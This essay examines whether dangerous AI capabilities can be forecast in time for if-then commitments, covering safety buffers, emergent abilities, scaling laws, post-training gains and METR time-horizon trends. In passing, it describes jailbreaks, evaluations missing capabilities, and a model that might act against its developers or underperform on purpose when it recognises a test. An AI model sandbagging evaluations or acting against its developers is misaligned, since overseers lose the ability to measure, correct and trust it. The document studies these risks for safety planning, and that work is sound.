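# Can dangerous AI capabilities be forecast early enough for if-then commitments to work?

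## The early warning that if-then commitments assume, and the case against it

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a future AI model gains a named dangerous capability, its developer will put named protections in place, and will delay the model's release or stop developing it further until it has done so. The level of capability that triggers the promise is called the capability threshold, and the protections are called mitigations. Common mitigations include blocking harmful requests from users and guarding the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, against theft. A company's published set of such promises is usually called a responsible scaling policy or frontier safety framework. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and by late 2024 sixteen companies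 had pledged to write one.

If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, because a developer has to adopt the mitigations only if the capability appears. But some mitigations take years to build, so the commitments assume that somebody will see the capability coming years ahead. The warning margin is the time between a usable warning and the moment a model reaches the threshold. If this margin is shorter than the time needed to build the mitigation, the developer must either stop and wait or break its commitment.

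### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky worked on if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and described them at length in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he is married to Anthropic's president and so has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

His worked example is a model that can advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. The threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is roughly that the model would give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a substantial chance (say, above 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model reaches this threshold, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and may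 store it only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

Neither condition is easy to meet. In 2024 users could still "jailbreak" models, or talk them out of their refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, and nobody knew when that would end. Anyone who holds the weights can strip out the refusal training, so refusals offer little protection unless the weights are secure, and that security takes a long time to build. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) guessed that protecting models two tiers above its then-current ones from state-level thieves would take new security research and "multiple years of advance planning".

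*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) makes this slowness a criterion for using if-then commitments. A developer can adopt a quick, cheap mitigation as soon as the risk looks plausible, without such a commitment. The commitments are meant for mitigations that are costly or need long preparation, and these are the cases where having little warning does the most damage.

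The warning is supposed to come from evaluations, which test whether a model has, or is close to having, a given capability. In the weapons example, the ideal evaluation would give novices the model and a laboratory, then compare their success with that of a control group. Nobody can run this test because it would involve making the weapon, so Karnofsky describes substitutes. Volunteers could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen. A human expert could stand in for a future model, answering novices over Slack, to show which steps they most need help with. The easiest option is to ask the model itself exam questions in biology and chemistry, and most evaluations at the time did this.

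Such tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is presumably a long way from the threshold. This inference depends on elicitation, which means drawing the best performance out of the model. Testers may have to fine-tune the model (train it further on similar tasks), try many prompts, or build scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. If they do this well, a model should start to pass the easy tests before it becomes dangerous, and the developer can act at that point. The deliberate gap between the result that triggers action and the threshold is called the safety buffer.

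Karnofsky concedes that capabilities may change quickly and in ways that are hard to predict. He doubts that anyone will ever fully rule out a threshold capability in a given model, partly because of post-training enhancements, which are gains from better prompts, tools or fine-tuning after the main training. He also would not count on the framework being mature enough to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if they arrived within a few years. Still, he argues that foresight need not be perfect, because many different threats call for the same mitigations. This argument is persuasive for weight security, which helps against almost any misuse of a stolen model, but less so for blocking harmful requests, because the developer has to know which requests to block.

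Easy tests also become less useful once models begin to pass them, because a pass doesn't show that a model is dangerous and developers can no longer take reassurance from a failure. Karnofsky proposes the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model succeeds, no practical test could rule out the capability, and the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has it. Limit evals also give the designers of cheaper tests something to aim at. But their accuracy leaves less time to respond, because a test that closely resembles the real danger gives a clear answer only when the danger is close, and a laboratory trial with human volunteers itself takes months.

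### How much time a safety buffer buys

METR, then called ARC Evals, had described the same tension a year earlier in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It wanted evaluations that reliably catch early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms, and admitted that nobody could be sure of building them. A trigger set far below the threshold gives more time but also produces more false alarms. METR also used "scaling" to include better tools, prompting and fine-tuning as well as larger training runs. By that definition, a model can still move towards a threshold months after its training ends.

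Anthropic's 2023 policy measured the buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles with no extra hardware. Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and aimed to have the tests trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute that would raise real concern. It also committed to testing every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

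Anthropic's tests for autonomous capabilities are an example of how a company builds a buffer. Anthropic drafted tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours and are simpler than copying itself and surviving on the open internet would be for a model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would trigger the warning. These thresholds were set low so that the warning would come early. Whether they correspond to a factor of six, rather than two or twenty, is a separate empirical question.

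If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a buffer of factor *f* lasts 12 × log *f* / log *g* months. At an illustrative growth rate of tenfold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts a little over nine months, assuming the test takes place just as the model reaches the trigger. If the model instead falls just short of the trigger at one test, and effective compute has risen fourfold by the next, the remaining buffer is a factor of only 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, which lasts about two months at the same growth rate.

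| Growth in effective compute per year | Time in the full 6x buffer | Time left after a near miss (1.5x) |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 15.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 10x | 9.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 30x | 6.3 months | 1.4 months |

Quarterly tests make the worst case less severe if growth is smooth. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it increases by a factor of only about 1.8 in three months, so the next test would catch the near miss with about six months to spare. The tests help much less when one large training run makes the whole jump between two tests.

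Even the most generous figure in the table falls short of "multiple years". But Anthropic intended the buffer to let it halt training before a model crossed the threshold. The halt would then last until the mitigations were ready, so the buffer did not have to cover the time needed to build them. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause. If a model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic has since revised the policy many times, up to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and has dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

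Without a pause, the extra time has to come from a forecast that somebody acts on before any test triggers. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper suggests that a company that expects to reach a threshold in some number of years can work backwards from that date to staff its security and safeguards teams. Anthropic likewise promised to forecast capabilities internally before each training run, though only to inform its executives and board. Full early warning therefore needs a forecast years ahead, to start the work, and a test months ahead, to confirm that the threshold is close.

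### The case that no usable warning will come

The best-known objection predates if-then commitments. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) concerns AI that matches people across the board, rather than any single dangerous skill. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky concludes that besides evidence of a fire, people also need to know that everyone else knows about it, so that they can leave without looking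 foolish. A fire alarm creates that common knowledge, but he expects nothing to create it for AI, because people will be able to dispute every sign. When a computer wins at chess or Go, for example, observers can always decide that the game was easier than they had thought.

Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone can forecast the timing. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that if the people closest to a breakthrough cannot see it coming, those who know less have no chance. He says he once asked a panel of eminent AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. He got two hesitant answers. One was a score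 of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense that uses ambiguous pronouns. The best result was then 50 to 60%, and within months a paper reported up to 70%.

He concludes that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible beyond a year or two. If that holds for particular capabilities, no company can plan a mitigation that takes longer. But the historical evidence for this conclusion is thin. Wright's and Fermi's predictions are memorable because they were wrong, and two such cases are too few to establish how often experts miss a development that is three years away.

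If-then commitments partly answer the argument about common knowledge, because they are an attempt to agree on the alarm beforehand. One reader of the essay said that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to, and suggested that people might be drilled to respond to a more or less arbitrary advance in AI in the same way. METR made a related argument for responsible scaling policies, which it saw as practice for later regulation. Yudkowsky doubted that such an alarm would work. He expected that any two people who proposed one would propose different ones, and that institutions that neglect a danger today would not become competent when a sign appeared.

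In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gives a reason why capability itself might jump. He predicts that a developer will at some point train a system that generalises far beyond its training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific practice in its most dangerous feats. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and compares it to human evolution. Natural selection never trained humans to build rockets, but general intelligence enabled them to fly faster, higher and with more cargo than any other animal. Soares also predicts that the system's good behaviour will not generalise along with its abilities, so training that had seemed to make it safe will fail when it is most needed. If he is right, tests of separate skills could show no sign of danger until the turn happens.

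Soares responds to the charge that his model is unfalsifiable. He admits that it has the "inconvenient property" that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects has already appeared. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing systems pass certain levels of capability without a sharp turn. He cannot specify those levels, though he hopes to recognise them when he sees them, so nobody can write a test for them.

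Yudkowsky and Soares later made a different argument in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that warnings exist but deny that anyone can use them. Their example is OceanGate, the company whose submersible *Titan* imploded in June 2023. OceanGate had fitted the hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and cited this monitoring in reply to its critics. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the gauges recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company treated it as an emergency, because they had no theory of carbon-fibre hulls that could tell them which readings were dangerous. An if-then commitment improves on OceanGate's approach by fixing in advance which reading calls for which action. But the developer still has to choose that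 reading, and Anthropic chose its factor of six by judgement, without a mature theory to base it on.

Yudkowsky and Soares are also not reassured by smooth trends. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* they acknowledge that the length of task AI can complete has grown along a fairly regular curve, but they compare this growth to nuclear fission. The number of new neutrons that each neutron releases can rise gradually, yet the reaction dies out when that number is below one and runs away when it is above one. In *Will there be warning shots?* they add that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so small disasters may never precede a large one.

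The objection that bears most directly on company policies comes from two other MIRI researchers. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that an evaluation can set a lower bound on a model's capability but never an upper one, because a model that fails a test might pass if the tester found a better method. On one part of CyberSecEval 2, a test of hacking ability, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a class of software flaw. With new scaffolding from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The model received no further training in between, so a safety buffer measured in training computation would not have registered the change. This is why Anthropic's quarterly tests and METR's broad definition of scaling matter. But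 skilled testers did find the missing capability, so the case is at least as much evidence against careless elicitation as against evaluation in general.

Barnett and Thiergart describe how a buffer is supposed to work and two ways it can fail. In the intended case, an easier precursor capability appears well before the dangerous one, a test detects it, and the developer has time to act. The first failure occurs when the gap between the two capabilities is smaller than expected, so a model can cross it between two tests, which would be a worse version of the near miss calculated above. The second occurs when there is no gap, because a single cause, such as a better training method, produces both capabilities together. More frequent testing would help with the first failure but not the second.

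They think a missing warning is more serious for some risks than for others. If the risk is that people will misuse the model, a thorough test after training can still catch a sudden capability before release, and the developer can withhold the model. But the weights already exist by then, so the developer needs protection against theft in place beforehand. If the risk is that the model itself will act against its developers, even a test straight after training may come too late, because the danger could begin during training or internal use. Such a model might also underperform on purpose when it recognises a test.

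### The replies, and what evidence can test

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose organisation housed ARC Evals, answered sceptics of responsible scaling policies in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* in October 2023. He thought that stronger signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements would then lead developers either to manage the risk or to pause once their protections were clearly inadequate. He thought a very good policy, effectively implemented, might cut the risk tenfold, and worried mainly about whether developers would adopt such policies and carry them out. One commenter called the tenfold figure "wild" because much depends on how hard the underlying problem is. Christiano claimed less for the policies companies had actually written, crediting them in the post's opening summary with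 creating urgency and making a pause more likely. He granted that a durable, enforced global pause would reduce the risk further.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied in a post from the same month, "RSPs are pauses done right". In his view, a responsible scaling policy (RSP) is already a pause, with stated conditions for starting and ending it. Both replies rely on the pause to make up for a short warning. Neither requires anyone to predict capabilities years ahead, as long as the tests trigger in time and the developer actually stops. If the developer is unwilling to stop, the commitments depend entirely on the forecast.

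Much of this dispute can be tested against evidence. Scaling studies can show whether particular capabilities rise steadily with effective compute or appear abruptly, as in the reports of "emergent abilities", and whether easier skills come first. Yudkowsky's argument from Wright and Fermi depends on how often such forecasts fail, and the record of past forecasts is a better guide to that than two anecdotes. Company records can show whether tests triggered before models reached the thresholds and whether the mitigations were ready. That question became pressing enough for Karnofsky to publish a reassessment in 2026.

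The sharp left turn is much harder to test this way. Smooth progress so far is what we would expect if Soares were wrong, but it is also compatible with a turn that hasn't happened yet. A series of accurate forecasts could therefore justify relying on early warning for a specific skill in the next model or two, such as advice on weapons, but it would barely count as evidence against his claim about far more capable systems.

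## Can capabilities be predicted from training compute?

Before training a language model, a developer can predict quite accurately how well it will guess the next word of a text. The average error in these guesses, called the loss, falls along a smooth curve as the developer increases compute, data and model size together. The simplest formula for this curve, or scaling law, is loss = *a* × *C*^(−*b*), where *C* is training compute and the developer estimates *a* and *b* from smaller models. If *b* were 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by 11%. If dangerous capabilities tracked compute this closely, a company could tell from the compute planned for its next training run whether the model would cross a capability threshold.

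Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, explained why specific capabilities usually can't be predicted from training compute. They worked at Anthropic, which published its first responsible scaling policy about a year and a half later. A model's loss averages over a vast range of text, so one skill can change abruptly while the average hardly moves. They compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than as a seasonal average.

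The clearest example was arithmetic in GPT-3, which OpenAI built in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. At 280 billion, Gopher scored 60%. This example is weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested a model in the roughly fortyfold gap between the small versions and the large one. When Google's models wrote many programs for a given problem, the share that solved it barely improved over a hundredfold increase in model size, reaching 6%, then rose to 13% when the size doubled to 138 billion parameters.

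Ganguli and his co-authors had the impression that jumps in capability affected a minority of tasks but were not especially rare. They called for a systematic study of how often jumps happen and whether any leading indicators precede them. They wanted publicly funded computing so that academics could examine large models, more red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour before release), and government support for measuring what deployed systems can do. They also proposed evaluations that search for unknown abilities instead of checking a fixed list, since a developer may not know that a model has a skill until someone tests for it. If-then commitments don't address this problem, because they cover only capabilities that someone has thought to name.

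### Whether the jumps are real

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the phenomenon its usual name. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collects dozens of cases, including Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times the compute. Some techniques were emergent too. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its intermediate steps, helped with maths problems only in models trained with more than roughly 10^23 operations. A tester who sees no benefit from a technique on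 today's model could therefore be wrong to drop it when testing the next one.

A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If the steps are independent and its chance of success on each is *p*, its chance of completing the task is *p*^10.

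| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The left-hand column improves steadily, while the right-hand column seems to rise suddenly from zero. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden. With 100 attempts, a model in the top row has about a 90% chance of scoring zero, and a tester would need around 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

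Schaeffer and his co-authors found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When they regraded GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the apparent jump in performance became a gradual improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more problems, even the small models scored above chance. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image models, where nobody had reported emergence, by choosing a sufficiently strict metric.

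The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already measured the probability that models gave to the correct answers on six emergent tasks, and found that it rose even among small models whose scores stayed flat. They noted that this didn't explain why scores jumped or predict at what scale they would. The later paper explains much of the jump, but it does so by regrading existing results, which is easier than predicting new ones.

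The paper does show that a flat score is poor evidence that a model is making no progress. Danger could still increase suddenly, although an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, suggested that the paper could perhaps end that concern. Someone making a weapon fails even if nine steps out of ten are correct. Karnofsky's threshold for weapons advice was a success rate above roughly 10%. In the table, a model crosses it when its accuracy per step reaches about 0.8, and the previous model, at 0.5, would have looked harmless on any test of the whole task. The jump in risk would be real, even though a tester who had tracked accuracy per step could have foreseen it.

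But testers have to know which steps to track, because an average can mislead them. Suppose a model performs nine steps with 99% reliability and the tenth with 10%. Its average is 0.9, which corresponds to a 35% chance of success in the table, but its actual chance is 9%. If the next model performs the tenth step with 90% reliability, the chance of success rises to 82%. It therefore helps to study where novices get stuck, as Karnofsky proposed. Lenient scoring also gives testers more time. Under Anthropic's old rule of one success in ten tries, a model with an 11% success rate would pass about two times in three.

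Some changes do seem to be abrupt even when measured better. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) responded to the criticism with continuous measures of what happens inside the model, and still found discontinuities during training. But a sudden change can be predictable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that an earlier internal change could be used to forecast when small models would develop "induction heads", a mechanism for continuing patterns seen earlier in the text. The forecasts passed a blind test whose terms the researchers had fixed beforehand. The internal change is the kind of leading indicator that Ganguli's group had asked for, though so far it has been shown for only one elementary ability.

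### Predicting test scores from scale

Other researchers set aside the question of emergence and tried to predict scores directly. An early attempt was Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by David Owen. Owen took 36 models spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, estimated each one's loss from its size and training data, and fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to benchmark score. To test this method, he held out the larger models' results and checked how well the curve predicted them. For overall scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of BIG-Bench's more difficult tasks, forecasts across a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 percentage points on average. For individual tasks, Owen (2024) reported an average error of 18 points. More than half the tasks had errors below 10 points, so a minority of very large errors raised the average.

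An 18-point miss matters less when scores rise steeply with compute. On a task where scores climb from 20% to 80% over a tenfold increase in compute, it is equivalent to misjudging compute by a factor of about 1.9 near the midpoint, or a little over three months if compute grows tenfold a year. A sixfold buffer could cover that error but not the worst misses, which matter because a dangerous capability is a single task rather than an average of many. Owen also found that the method needs some progress to extrapolate from, so it doesn't work when every available model scores near zero.

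*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) improved on this by using compute to predict general ability, and general ability to predict the score on the target task. The paper compared 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and found that three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. One factor, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% alone. Within a family, each factor rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, but families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. The target score follows an S-curve in the three factors, and the curve is the same for every family.

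The hardest test used tasks that Wei's group had labelled emergent. Ruan and his co-authors fitted their curves only to weak models, many of them barely above chance, and predicted where the performance of stronger ones would rise sharply. The predictions were accurate, and much better than predictions from training compute alone. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that acts over many steps. They published their fitted curves in May 2024, and four months later they found that the curves still predicted performance well for 20 new models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

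These results support the idea behind safety buffers, which is that models gain easier skills first and so give warning of harder ones. They give less support for forecasting from compute, because a company that knows only how much compute it will use must still guess how efficient the next model will be. Forecasters can avoid compute by extrapolating general ability from release dates and then fitting an S-curve that relates ability to performance on the task, but this assumes that the trend over time will continue.

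The methods of 2026 are more precise, mostly because they make narrower predictions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the conventional S-curve with a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier ones, because performance on some tasks plateaus or gets worse with scale. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-curve. But it needs scores from earlier in the training run, so it is more useful for deciding whether to stop training than for planning security work years ahead.

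In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what benchmark scores the best developers can reach with a given amount of compute. Using about 7,000 models, most of them fine-tuned by many different groups, they drew a curve for each of six benchmarks that 98% of models should score below. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. Mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept exceeding the scores that the same compute had previously allowed. At 10^24 operations, the curve put the limit at 54% on a set of hard maths problems, but such a figure goes out of date quickly. The tests on newer models also covered only amounts of compute that older models had already reached, so they show whether the relationship lasts over time but not whether it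 extends to larger models than anyone has built.

All of this work predicts benchmark scores, but the thresholds in if-then commitments concern harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes fitting a statistical model that relates public benchmark scores to the results of past uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Developers could then estimate the danger of a new model without waiting months for another trial. The predictors could differ between biology and hacking. However, few such trials exist, and a relationship fitted to a handful of older models may be least reliable for the first dangerous one. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still described a model's loss as predictable before training, but individual capabilities as liable to break the trend.

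### Gains after training

A forecast based on training compute can also fail because the model improves after training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured such post-training enhancements by how many times more training compute an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced one. This multiple, the compute-equivalent gain, can be compared with a safety buffer. For example, OpenAI researchers had taught a model to check 100 of its own attempted answers to a maths problem and submit the most promising. With this technique, a model with 6 billion parameters outperformed one with 175 billion that lacked it. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 26.

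| Enhancement | Tested on | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among many programs (AlphaCode) | Programming | about 6x | 0.45% | under 2x |
| Writing out steps (chain of thought) | Many benchmarks | over 9x | none | 10x |
| Agent scaffolding (LATS) | Programming | over 10x | none | about 80x |
| Using a calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | Facts, maths, dates | over 20x | 0.1% | unchanged |
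| Checking 100 answers | Maths | over 26x | 0.05% | 200x |

Any one of these techniques would use up a sixfold buffer. If compute grows tenfold a year, a 26-fold gain equals about seventeen months of growth, while the buffer covers only about nine. The techniques are also cheap enough for people outside the large companies to develop.

The comparison overstates the problem in some ways. A buffer only has to cover gains that arrive after the test, and good testers will already have used the known techniques. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does best, and a gain in arithmetic may not improve laboratory advice. Davidson and his co-authors got much lower figures for chain of thought when they used a different set of models. The measure also becomes unreliable where extra training hardly helps. For one maths benchmark their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million, and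 they judged some of these results implausibly high. They had little confidence in any single estimate, and suspected that combining techniques brings diminishing returns. Most of the gains they found still exceeded five, so a buffer of six looks too small for any capability that a new technique happens to suit.

Anthropic's quarterly retests are no help against later gains once someone has stolen the weights or the developer has published them.

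More recent work is more informative about which gains to expect than about their total size. Ruan and colleagues could predict from small models how much chain-of-thought prompting would help larger ones, so the effects of known techniques can be forecast to some extent, but not the effects of techniques nobody has invented yet. Zhang and colleagues found that models did almost as well on tests of knowledge before fine-tuning as their best fine-tuned versions did, but far worse in mathematics and in following instructions. If dangerous skills behave similarly, recalling facts about pathogens needs a smaller buffer than planning and troubleshooting an experiment, so it makes little sense to use a single factor for every threshold. Mathematics is also where reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, have made some of their largest gains.

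### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws set thresholds for training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses 10^26. Neither figure is a forecast that danger begins there. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend such thresholds as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, because compute is easy to measure and tends to rise with capability. They don't consider compute sufficient on its own and would also test what the model can do.

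A compute threshold can flag many harmless models without doing much damage, because their developers only have to carry out some unnecessary tests and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, since it may escape scrutiny altogether. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, argued in 2024 that this risk made fixed thresholds shortsighted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and lists several ways around a threshold. A developer can use more inference-time compute (the computation a model uses while answering), train a small model on a larger one's outputs (distillation), or fine-tune an existing model with less than 1% of the original compute.

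Fixed compute thresholds also cover more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 training operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from academics and policy experts, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to allow for changes to both the metric and the threshold value.

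Raising the compute threshold would reduce the burden on harmless models, but it would also let through more small models that are dangerous. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) avoids this trade-off by defining frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed limit on compute. This definition is closer to what regulators care about, but it gives them less notice, because developers can report planned compute before training starts but can't test capabilities until they have a model.

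## How forecasts of AI progress have fared, and how often technologies jump

A forecaster can plot the best score at each date and extend the line, without guessing how efficiently a developer will use its training compute. The line reflects everything that improves models, including better chips, better algorithms and more spending. It stays accurate as long as their combined effect is steady, but progress sped up in 2024.

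### Reasoning models and the faster trend

The speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. To make one, developers start with a model that already writes fluently and give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions or programming tasks with a set of tests. The model writes out a long attempt at each problem. Reinforcement learning then makes the patterns in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. After many rounds, the model tends to split problems into parts, check its work and drop approaches that aren't working. These steps take a lot of text, so letting the model write for longer often improves its answers, but it also uses more computation.

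Suppose one model answers a hard question in 200 words and a reasoning version of it writes 20,000. The reasoning version uses roughly a hundred times as much inference-time compute, though training it may have taken only a little more compute. A forecast based on training compute alone would treat the two models as nearly the same and miss most of the difference in capability. Test results now also depend on how much text the tester lets a model write, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a check that this limit was high enough for each model.

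Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), measured the speed-up on four metrics: an index that combines many benchmarks, an index of maths tests, a coding test called WeirdML, and METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch tested eight curves on each metric, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the earlier results, scored the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another result and repeated the test.

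Progress had accelerated on every metric except WeirdML. On the other three, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, so a change would have been hard to detect.

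Epoch cautions that the three accelerating metrics mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check answers and so provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. By this reasoning, AI should improve faster at hacking than at laboratory biology, because a computer can immediately check whether an attack on software has worked. The two-line curve also came too late to serve as a warning, because in 2023 there were no reasoning models to fit the second line to.

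METR's estimates show how much warning time can be lost when progress speeds up. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, March 2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it was doubling about every seven months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A threshold at eight times the current horizon is three doublings away, which takes about 21 months at the first rate and 11 at the second. A company with 18 months of security work to do would finish three months before the threshold at the first rate and seven months after it at the second.

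The horizon itself also grew faster than projected. In March 2025, the best models managed tasks of about an hour. At seven months per doubling, they would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026 and 27 hours around the end of 2027. Kinniment and her co-authors measured up to 27 hours in November 2026, about a year ahead of that projection, though they used a new and harder set of tasks.

Some people noticed the change early. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 historically. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days on its old tasks and 89 days on a revised set. The November figure of about 110 days doesn't show that the trend sped up again during 2026. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in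 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that, by Epoch's index, Anthropic's models had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI doing AI research, though with wide uncertainty. If that feedback grows, the horizon could double even faster than it has recently.

### Why the time horizon is getting harder to measure

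To calculate a time horizon, METR times skilled people on each task, fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success, and finds the point where the chance is 50%. This works well only if some tasks are too hard for the model, and by late 2025 METR was running short of such tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is eleven times the bottom, which is three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the November rate. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

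Longer tasks help, but they take a lot of work to write and time. METR has no human timings for most of its longest tasks and has relied on estimates, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results, allowing for uncertainty in the human times in various ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would shift the date when models reach a given threshold by more than four months.

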